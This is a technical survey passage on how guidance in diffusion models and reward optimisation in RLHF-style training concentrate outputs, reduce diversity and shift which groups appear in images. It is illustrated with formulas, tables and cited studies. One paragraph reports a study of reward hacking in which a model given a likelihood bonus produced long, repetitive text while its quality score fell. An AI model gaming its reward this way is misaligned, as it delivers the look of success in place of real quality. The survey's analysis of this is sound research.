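Some guidance methods can raise precision, the share of generated images that could be real, without lowering recall. The best evidence is in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025). Its method, dynamic guidance, uses a separate classifier, so it is not classifier-free. Ordinary classifier guidance fixes a class at the start and pushes every step towards it, even when the starting noise suits another class. Dynamic guidance instead uses the classifier at each step to find the class that the partly denoised image most resembles, and pushes towards that class.

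Dynamic guidance is meant to remove only the mixtures that make no sense. In one test, every training picture contained copies of a single shape, and the researchers counted generated pictures that mixed shapes as errors. Dynamic guidance removed 74% of the errors, while ordinary classifier guidance removed 11%. In one faulty picture they examined closely, dynamic guidance strengthened the push away from mixed shapes and left the push on the shapes' position unchanged.

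On ImageNet, the outcome depended on which of the 1,000 denoising steps used guidance. Denoising runs from pure noise at step 1,000 to a finished picture at step 0.

| Guided steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 600 to 200 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 800 to 400 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Applying guidance from step 600 to step 200 raised precision by 11 points without lowering recall. Triaridis and colleagues nevertheless preferred the window from step 800 to step 400, which had the highest precision but lowered recall by nine points.

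Recall can stay stable while some classes lose share because, as the example of C showed, it does not fall when a mode gets rarer without vanishing. Triaridis and colleagues report that their method over-represents some classes. They suggest that the sampler drifts towards classes that are easy for the classifier to identify, which is the same bias as in the doctor example.

An improvement in both accuracy and FID is even weaker evidence. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steer a model by adjusting its internal activations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 96.6% of their images belonged to the requested class, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method, and FID improved from 73.9 to 41.4. Better image quality alone could explain an FID improvement of that size.

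### Who appears in the pictures

There is little direct evidence on whether guidance changes who appears in text-to-image output. Three of the studies below vary w and count people. All three measure gender, one also measures race, and none measures skin tone or the mix of ages.

Kim and colleagues have the most data. They wrote four prompts for each of 25 occupations with known US workforce figures, and generated 300 images per prompt at each of several guidance weights. An automatic classifier labelled the people in the images as men or women. The table compares the results at the lowest and highest weights.

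| | Stable Diffusion 3 (w = 1.5 to 7.5) | FLUX.2 (w = 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: prompts where guidance enlarged the majority | 75% | 96% |
| Average increase in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Mostly female jobs: prompts where guidance enlarged the majority | 71% | 40% |
| Average increase in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

Guidance changes who appears in generated images, and in FLUX.2 it mostly increases the share of men. Unlike GAN truncation, it does not always favour the majority group.

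The equation for guided odds explains why. Guidance raises the share of women if the prompt makes women more common than they are without a prompt, and lowers it if the prompt makes them less common, whether or not they are the majority. Kim and colleagues plotted the share of women at high guidance against the share at low guidance. The two shares were equal at 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, which suggests that both models generate more women than men without a prompt. In FLUX.2, a job whose pictures show 55% women without guidance would then be below the no-prompt level, so by the equation its share would fall to about 25% at w = 5.

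To check this, the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, which is the idea behind their fairness sampler. The neutral points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification narrowed in both models, which is good evidence for the mechanism. They don't know why the models lean towards women without a prompt, because neither developer has published its training data, but they suspect an attempt at rebalancing that backfires once guidance is on.

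A small artificial test by Kim and colleagues supports the same account. They trained a model on images of red and green digits, with the digit standing in for a job and the colour for gender. The share of red images ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the generated shares were within about 2 percentage points of the training shares. Guidance widened the gap, and about two thirds of the shift occurred between the two lowest guidance weights. The shares shifted in the opposite direction when the same model was guided with a classifier trained on reversed colours.

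The results for race were less consistent, and a group's size alone did not predict whether it would shrink. In Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers tested with four racial groups, the two most different guidance weights gave racial mixes about 20 points apart on average, meaning that at least one person in five would have to change group to turn one mix into the other. For "author", the largest group grew and a minority shrank. The opposite happened for "singer" and "scientist", and for "photographer" two groups grew.

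In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a collection of faces in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men, then asked it for young or old faces. The generated faces matched this stereotype less often than the collection did when guidance was weak and there were few sampling steps, and more often when guidance was strong. A young man is a valid but untypical example of "young" in that collection, so the study is close to the doctor example, but with real faces as training data.

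Guidance seems to matter less in Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least above the lowest weights. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested the model with weights up to 20, but on only three prompts, which is too few to generalise from. Lawyers looked consistently masculine, librarians looked consistently feminine, and scientists stayed near parity. The skew for lawyers and librarians may have been present before guidance became strong.

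Fine-tuning a model for gender balance at one guidance weight does not guarantee balance at others. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adjusted towards equal numbers of men and women at w = 7.5. Between w = 2.5 and w = 12.5, the share of women in images of a given job still varied by an average of 19 percentage points in one version and 13 in the other.

### Training data, captions or guidance?

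A skewed set of pictures can have several causes, and changing only w separates one of them from the rest. Taking w = 1 as the reference, the decomposition that Kim and colleagues use is

total departure = (share at w − share at w = 1) + (share at w = 1 − target share)

The first bracket is the effect of guidance, because the model, prompts and training data are the same on both sides of the subtraction. The second bracket is what the model does without guidance, and its value depends on the choice of target.

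Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, 20% of those generated at guidance weight w = 1, and 12% of those generated at the default weight. Guidance then accounts for 8 of the 13 percentage points lost. If only 18% of the training pictures with captions comparable to the prompt show women, the difference between the w = 1 output and the training data changes from −5 to +2 points, while the effect of guidance stays at −8.

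Seshadri and colleagues found that, across 62 occupations, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. Differences in captions partly explain this gap. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, so the training pictures include many women whom a plain prompt for "a mechanic" would probably not produce. When the researchers compared the output only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt and did not mention gender, the gap shrank to 4.4 points.

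Guidance could account for some of those 4.4 points, but the study used only one guidance weight, so its results can't show how much. The study also found very little amplification when it used the training captions as prompts. That doesn't rule out an effect of guidance, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, and a prompt for a "young female mechanic" leaves no gender split for guidance to exaggerate.

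The number of denoising steps matters as well as w. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps while keeping guidance fixed. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the share of women ranged from about one lawyer in 20 down to one in 77. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. The researchers suspect that the rougher approximations in a short run divert some images from the most common path. A comparison of two guidance weights therefore needs to use the same number of steps for both.

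All of these counts depend on automatic labels, and most of the studies discard pictures in which the face or gender is unclear. If guidance makes people easier to classify, as it is meant to, the discarded pictures will differ from one weight to the next. For example, a picture of a woman that is discarded without guidance (w = 1) because the classifier can't label it confidently may be counted at w = 7.5, where she is clearer. Labeling pictures by hand at a few weights would show how much this affects the counts.

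Setting the guidance weight w back to 1 restores the learned proportions, but the pictures are looser and less polished. This no longer works once developers train a new model on guided pictures, as they do to make faster versions of an image generator. Reinforcement learning on image models changes the weights directly.

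## Why reward optimisation concentrates probability

Preference tuning trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the main model's outputs, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Even with perfect data and training, the target distribution is often more concentrated than the raters' preferences.

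### The objective and its optimum

A reward model gives each output y a score r(y). Most follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one output to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

An even split corresponds to a gap of zero, a 51/49 split to a gap of 0.04, and a 70/30 split to a gap of 0.85.

The model in training is the policy, π. A policy that maximised the average reward and nothing else would always give the highest-scoring output, so a 51/49 preference would become 100/0. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage:

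J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

To find the best possible policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is π*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula.

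The constant Z cancels when two outputs are compared:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and raters prefer the first by 51 to 49. At β = 0.01, the odds of the first answer over the second are exp(0.04/0.01), or about 55 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time.

Suppose raters prefer the first answer by 70 to 30, and the reference policy already gives it 90% of the time. At β = 1, the odds become 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, a split of about 95/5, which is more lopsided than either the raters' preferences or the reference policy.

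### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even when the reward model is accurate. The table shows the optimum for a reward model that has learned a 70/30 preference exactly.

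| Reference policy's split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 70/30 | 84/16 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 90/10 | 95/5 | 98/2 | 99.998/0.002 |
| 10/90 | 21/79 | 38/62 | 99.8/0.2 |

Only an even reference policy with β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. In the bottom row at β = 1, the answer most raters prefer appears only 21% of the time, because the reference policy rarely produced it.

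If the model has already learned how popular each answer is, the same formula applies that popularity a second time. Suppose the raters' preferences among answers A, B and C in the earlier question match the model's 70/25/5 split. At β = 1, the optimum squares each share and rescales the results to sum to 100%, giving 88.3/11.3/0.45, the same distribution that sampling at T = 0.5 produced. In general, when preferences match the model's shares, tuning acts like sampling at a temperature of β/(1 + β), which is about 0.09 at β = 0.1.

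A low β is not always a mistake, because only the ratio r/β affects the optimum. Reward models often overfit their training comparisons. If a reward model has doubled every reward gap, so that a 70/30 preference looks like 84/16, β = 2 corrects it. Xiao and colleagues accept that β can calibrate a reward model in this way. Stopping training early also reduces the distortion, but they point out that training still moves the model toward the wrong optimum.

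Whether 70/30 is the right target depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the raters only on questions with no single correct answer. Even then, the split can mean that 30% of people firmly hold another view, or that everyone finds the two answers close and wavers between them. Only the first case involves a minority view, but the comparisons can look the same in both.

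Their evidence for collapse in real models is weaker than the theory. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open language models, and found that the reference policy usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length explains the imbalance. If each token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less probable. But a viewpoint's probability is the sum over all its wordings, so two viewpoints can be equally common even when any two sampled responses differ enormously in probability.

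### Small gaps and equal rewards

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the formula for the odds to show that if the reference policy gives two outputs equally often, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Raters' mild preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, could easily produce a gap of that size.

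The other consequence is that outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference policy, whatever β is, because their reward gap is zero and the exponential equals 1. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% and wrong answer C 10%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 66.7% of the time, B 33.3% and C 0.0005%.

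GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to be highly probable. If the target is the model's learned distribution, it is a success, because B keeps its one-third share of the correct answers and only incorrect answers lose probability.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which output ends up more probable. In one simulation, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. Under the formula, the two are equally probable at β = 0.132, and the common output should be more probable above that value and the rarer one below it. The more probable output in the simulated policies changed from the common one to the rarer one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. For C in the 70/25/5 example to be as probable as A, its reward would have to exceed A's by β ln 14, or about 2.64β.

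These results apply to whole outputs. The share of a mode that contains many outputs is proportional to

π_ref(mode) × average of exp(r(y)/β) over the outputs in the mode

so at a low β the best wordings count for much more than the typical ones. Suppose two viewpoints start level. Every text for the first scores 1.0, while half the texts for the second score 0.5 and half score 1.2. The first has the higher average reward, but at β = 0.1 the second gets 79% of the probability. A viewpoint can therefore lose its place because the reward model does not find any of its wordings outstanding.

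### Other penalties

The penalty D(π‖π_ref) is the reverse KL divergence, which penalises π only lightly for omitting modes of π_ref. GX-Chen and colleagues show that switching to forward KL, D(π_ref‖π), which is known as the mode-covering direction, does not guarantee variety either. The textbook contrast comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks, where reverse KL fits one peak and forward KL spreads over both. A large language model is flexible enough to match either peak or both, so the variety of its outputs depends on which distribution the whole objective favours.

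With the forward penalty, that distribution is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded outputs again keep their old ratio. Unequal rewards still concentrate the distribution, though more gently. For the 51/49 preference with an even start, the forward penalty gives 89/11 at β = 0.01, compared with 98/2 for the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001 it leaves the second answer with 1.2%, while the reverse penalty leaves it with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

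The choice of divergence matters in practice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that this choice is key to preventing the loss of diversity but has been neglected. They link that loss to falling pass@k scores. Xiao and colleagues considered a broad family of divergences and found that none removes the reference policy's influence.

An entropy bonus, which directly rewards the policy for being spread out, does change the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. With a bonus of weight η, the optimum becomes proportional to

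π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If η equals β, a 90/10 split between equally good answers becomes 75/25. But the same exponent flattens the whole reference distribution, as a temperature of 2 would, so it also makes nonsense more likely unless the reward model reliably scores nonsense low. Small reward gaps are still amplified exponentially when both weights are low.

### Nonzero but never seen

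Juneja, Nathani and Wang argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty and an entropy bonus prevent mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every possible action a probability above zero. They use both to train a model to produce plausible mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

The premise is correct, since an exponential is never zero. But in the 51/49 example at β = 0.001, a system drawing a billion answers per second would take more than seven years, on average, to produce the second answer once, and truncation would remove that answer entirely.

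During training, small groups of samples usually miss a 1% mode. The model learns only from the outputs it samples, so an answer that never appears cannot earn a reward, however good it is.

### How training moves probability

The optimum describes where training should end, not the path it takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path in a simplified model. The policy has one logit zᵢ for each possible outcome, and training raises the average reward by gradient ascent, with no KL penalty. The logits then change at the rate

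dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the outcome's current probability and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the outcome's advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns from its own samples, and common outcomes contribute more of them.

In the example with correct answers A and B at 60% and 30%, and wrong answer C at 10%, the average reward is 0.9. A and B both have an advantage of 0.1, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.06 and B's at only 0.03, because A comes up twice as often. C's logit falls at a rate of 0.09. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows, although the two answers are equally good.

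Solving the equations for the whole path gives the following shares.

| Wrong answers (C) | A | B | Training time, relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| 1% | 79% | 20% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% | about 90 |

B loses a third of its share while the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Further training removes very few errors but keeps moving probability from B to A.

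Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, speeds this up. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a large group with 1% errors, that division makes every advantage about ten times larger. In this example, the model's distribution goes through the same changes, but faster.

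### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable for any policy that maximises expected reward, even if all the rewards are equal. Their own equation contradicts the claim about equal rewards. Without C, a policy split 67/33 between A and B would have an average reward of 1, both advantages would be zero, and the probabilities would not change. The gap between the probabilities of A and B can widen only if some outcome earns less than the others.

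They also describe the result as independent of the optimisation algorithm, but it depends on the update rule. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, analyse reward training of image generators with a different equation, borrowed from models of natural selection:

dwₖ/dt = wₖ (r̄ₖ − r̄)

Here wₖ is the share of mode k and r̄ₖ is its average reward. Under this rule, the ratio between two modes changes only if their average rewards differ, so A and B would keep their two-to-one ratio and end at 67/33. Natural policy gradient, an algorithm that corrects for how logits translate into probabilities, follows this rule in the simplified model. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes mode collapse to the update rule, and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

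Even under the natural-selection rule, a mode with a slightly lower reward than another shrinks steadily towards zero probability. Equal rewards are realistic for mathematics problems with an answer key, but much less so for essays or pictures.

A KL penalty changes the objective, so the proof by Sinha and colleagues no longer applies. With the penalty, A and B should end up at their original ratio of two to one. How strongly the penalty restores that ratio depends on β. Once the shares reach 79/20/1, a penalty with β = 0.1 pulls the ratio back about four times as strongly as the remaining errors push it apart. With β = 0.001, the errors push about 25 times as strongly as the penalty pulls, so a run of ordinary length may end far from the optimum.

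An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it already favoured before this training. At the theoretical optimum, the two answers would have kept their original ratio, so the training process probably added to the imbalance.

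### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues try to remove the reference policy's influence by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 70/30 preference produces a 70/30 split from any starting point. They call this preference matching and prove that no other penalty achieves it, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum.

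Preference matching fails on real text because it also discards the information about language in the reference policy. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model does not give all the meaningless ones very low scores. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, was above 2,300 for OPT-1.3B with preference matching, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

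Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability is at least α, and keeps a KL penalty where it is lower. They tested α from 0.1 to 0.5. Few complete answers are that probable, so the cut-off presumably applies to single tokens. The cut-off restores fluent text but brings back the problem of telling rare answers from rare errors. The table applies the formulas to the 70/25/5 example, with a single token deciding the answer, β = 1 and α = 0.1.

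| Method | If all three answers earn equal rewards | If rewards reflect 70/25/5 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 70/25/5 | 88.3/11.3/0.45 |
| Full preference matching | 33/33/33 | 70/25/5 |
| Practical version | 48.8/48.8/2.4 | 73.5/26.2/0.26 |

The practical version brings A and B close to the raters' split, but it gives C less probability than standard RLHF does because C falls below the cut-off.

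In tests on Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the practical version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. On OPT-1.3B, the best setting reduced it from 1.16 to 0.68. However, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT, although the original method was supposed to raise it. Responses also became about twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cut-off reduces diversity by steering the model towards probable responses. The experiments therefore show that the policy's preferences between pairs of texts moved closer to the reward model's, but they don't show that the model recovered minority answers.

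### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives each good but rare output just enough extra reward to cancel its low starting probability. For each batch of sampled outputs, the algorithm does the following:

1. It counts an output as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ.
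2. Among the good outputs, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
3. It replaces the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)], and leaves the other rewards alone.
4. It updates the policy as usual.

Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good outputs become equally probable. In the example with A at 60%, B at 30% and β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward rises to 1.07, which makes B as probable as A.

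In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both about equally often and gave as many correct outputs as ordinary training. The results on open-ended prompts were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations and scored it on a separate set of creative prompts.

| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
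|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a gain over GRPO that is much larger than the noise. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had removed. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, an established method, but the number of chemically distinct groups among them was usually no higher.

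One reason may be that MARA equalises probability across outputs rather than across modes. If one answer has a single acceptable wording and another has six, the optimum gives the second answer six times the probability of the first. The bonus also grows as an output becomes less probable under the reference policy, so a strange text that gets past the threshold receives a larger reward than an ordinary one.

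MARA also changes the learned distribution, because it gives equal probability to every answer that passes the threshold. If all three answers in the 70/25/5 example pass, C rises from 5% to 33%. That suits a search for different proofs or molecules, but it would badly misrepresent a population's opinions.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor pᵢ from the learning process by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The logits then follow

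dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

and come to rest where each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. In practice the algorithm, IPS-GRPO (for inverse probability scaling), estimates each probability by counting. Suppose a group of ten samples contains six copies of A, three of B and one of C. A's frequency is 0.6, so each copy gets a reward of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Each copy of B gets 3.33, and C gets 0. The group average is 2, so training now pushes A down although it is correct, and pushes B up. The pressure stops when A and B are equally common. To stop very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards, the algorithm never divides by less than a minimum frequency ε.

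The best evidence comes from HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions, all known in advance. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and measured the share of valid solutions it found over many samples.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
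| Logical expressions that fit a set of inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on different tasks, and they depend on the settings. On the causal graphs, the 43.9% recovery was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of four, recovery was only 17.6%, barely above GRPO's, because four samples give a poor estimate of how common each solution is.

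The molecule results need more caution. On the harder of two tasks, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 good molecules and REINVENT found one, but REINVENT's near-total failure probably reflects a difference in setup. In an earlier study, GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT with the same type of reward and the same threshold, and it found its first 100 good molecules within about 1,430 evaluations.

IPS-GRPO needs a rule for deciding when two outputs are the same outcome. A program can compare graphs and block structures exactly, but essays are hard to match this way. Rewards for bad outputs must also be very close to zero. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand bad ones have 0.01 each, the bad ones together get 91% of the probability. Like MARA, IPS-GRPO can only help outcomes that appear in the samples.

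### Reward-trained image generators

Image generators tuned with reward models such as PickScore and ImageReward show the same concentration. Liu and colleagues report that long training with GRPO produces nearly identical faces and camera angles. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes this loss of diversity from semantic collapse, in which excessive optimisation makes the content unrecognisable. Checking whether images still match their prompts would catch semantic collapse but could miss a loss of diversity.

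Optimising for a reward model can also remove groups of people from the images a generator produces. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that when ReNO, a method that optimises individual images for a higher reward, was used with two common reward models, pictures of diverse people converged on White subjects. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), fine-tuning a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore also often turned non-White faces into White ones. Reward training increases the share of whichever group the reward model scores higher, rather than the majority group as GAN truncation did, so balancing the generator's training data would not be enough to prevent the loss.

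Liu and colleagues add a bonus for rare kinds of picture. Their method, DiverseGRPO, generates a group of pictures for one prompt, sorts them into clusters by visual similarity, and gives each picture a bonus proportional to

√(number of pictures in the group / number in the picture's cluster)

In a group of 16 with clusters of 12, 3 and 1, the bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4. Because of the square root, they vary less than they would with the full division in IPS-GRPO. Clustering also avoids the need for exact matches, but a malformed picture that resembles no other will get the largest bonus, so the quality score has to outweigh it.

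DiverseGRPO also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the finished pictures. The usual KL penalty divides by the amount of noise added at each step, so it is weakest in those early steps. The new penalty is strong early and relaxes later. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, the two changes together raised semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at equal quality. The baseline was ordinary GRPO training, so this does not show that the model kept all the variety it had before training.

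If developers know which modes they want to protect, they can reward coverage directly. MultiMaxPO, the method in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), scores every picture in a set against each mode on a list, such as perceived-race categories, then adds up the highest score for each mode. Four clear pictures from one category earn 1 point, while three from that category and one from another earn 2. On prompts not used in training, the method improved a fairness score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev, without lowering image quality. One good picture per category earns full marks, so the objective guards against a group's complete absence from a set but does not control the group's share.

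## How preference data favours the typical and the majority

Reward optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Preference data can create such a difference before optimisation starts, by lowering a minority mode's reward in two ways. Raters tend to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability, and developers usually merge the choices of people who disagree into a single score.

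### Typicality bias

At the optimum described in the previous section, outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good outputs don't get equal rewards, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, and the reference policy's log-probability is a proxy for how typical the text is. The noise term ε is the same for every response to a prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good responses gets a higher reward.

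In the formula for the best policy, the typicality term contributes an extra factor of exp(α log π_ref(y) / β), which equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), and ε cancels in the rescaling. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, this is plain sharpening with a power of 1 + α/β. The table applies it to the 70/25/5 example.

| α/β | Power | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
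| 0 | 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 81.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0.03% |

A more accurate reward model would not help, since it would learn the raters' bias more accurately too.

To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used a regression to estimate how well the gap in this average predicted which response people rated more helpful. The regression gave α = 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. A response that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair was rated more helpful about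 59% of the time.

### Why 0.57 is not the exponent

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the regression that gave an α of 0.57 used the average per token. In a 200-token response the total is 200 times the average, so the equivalent α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, this gives a power of 1.03. If each answer were one fixed text of that length, C would fall from 5% to 4.7%. Using 0.57 without this conversion would wrongly give a power of 6.7 and leave C with one answer in about 50 million. The power also changes with length, so no single value describes a real set of responses.

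A per-token preference can still greatly reduce a viewpoint's share of outputs. Suppose two viewpoints start at 50% each, but people express the first in a few stock phrases and the second in many different ways, so that every text for the second is one standard deviation less predictable. On the Llama estimate, the second viewpoint's texts then earn 0.35 less reward. At β = 0.1, the odds become exp(3.5), or about 33 to 1, in favour of the first viewpoint, and the second drops to 3%.

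*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows the effect of a strong preference of this kind. The researchers trained a model on instructions that a program can check, and gave successful responses a bonus for their average per-token likelihood under the reference policy. The typical probability of a token rose from about 22% to 51%, while the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. The bonus was deliberate and explicit, so the experiment does not show how strongly human ratings favour typical text.

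### Bias or good judgement?

Raters may have good reasons to prefer likely text. The responses in each HelpSteer pair matched on correctness, but the likelier one could still have been clearer or more coherent. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyses the reasons annotators gave for their choices in a successor dataset, and only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style. This is weak evidence against a bias, because the annotators were told to focus on substance, and people may not notice that they like a text because it reads easily.

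A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same difficulty. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The test did not match the responses for quality, so the base models may just have given higher probabilities to better answers. The labels in one of the datasets came from GPT-4, not people.

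Raters may favour likely text out of pure bias or because it is clearer. The optimum is the same in both cases, because the reward rises with π_ref, but the remedy differs. Subtracting α log π_ref from the reward would undo a pure bias, whereas if likely text is also clearer, it would reward muddled writing. To help separate the two cases, raters could compare the same answer in common and unusual wording, and then compare a common and a rare answer in equally plain wording. Only a preference for the common answer in the second comparison would directly disadvantage minority viewpoints.

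*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued frequent tokens. They also scored references to some identity groups low, including Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful output. Text about those groups could therefore lose reward for reasons unrelated to how common it is.

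### Pooled comparisons as an election

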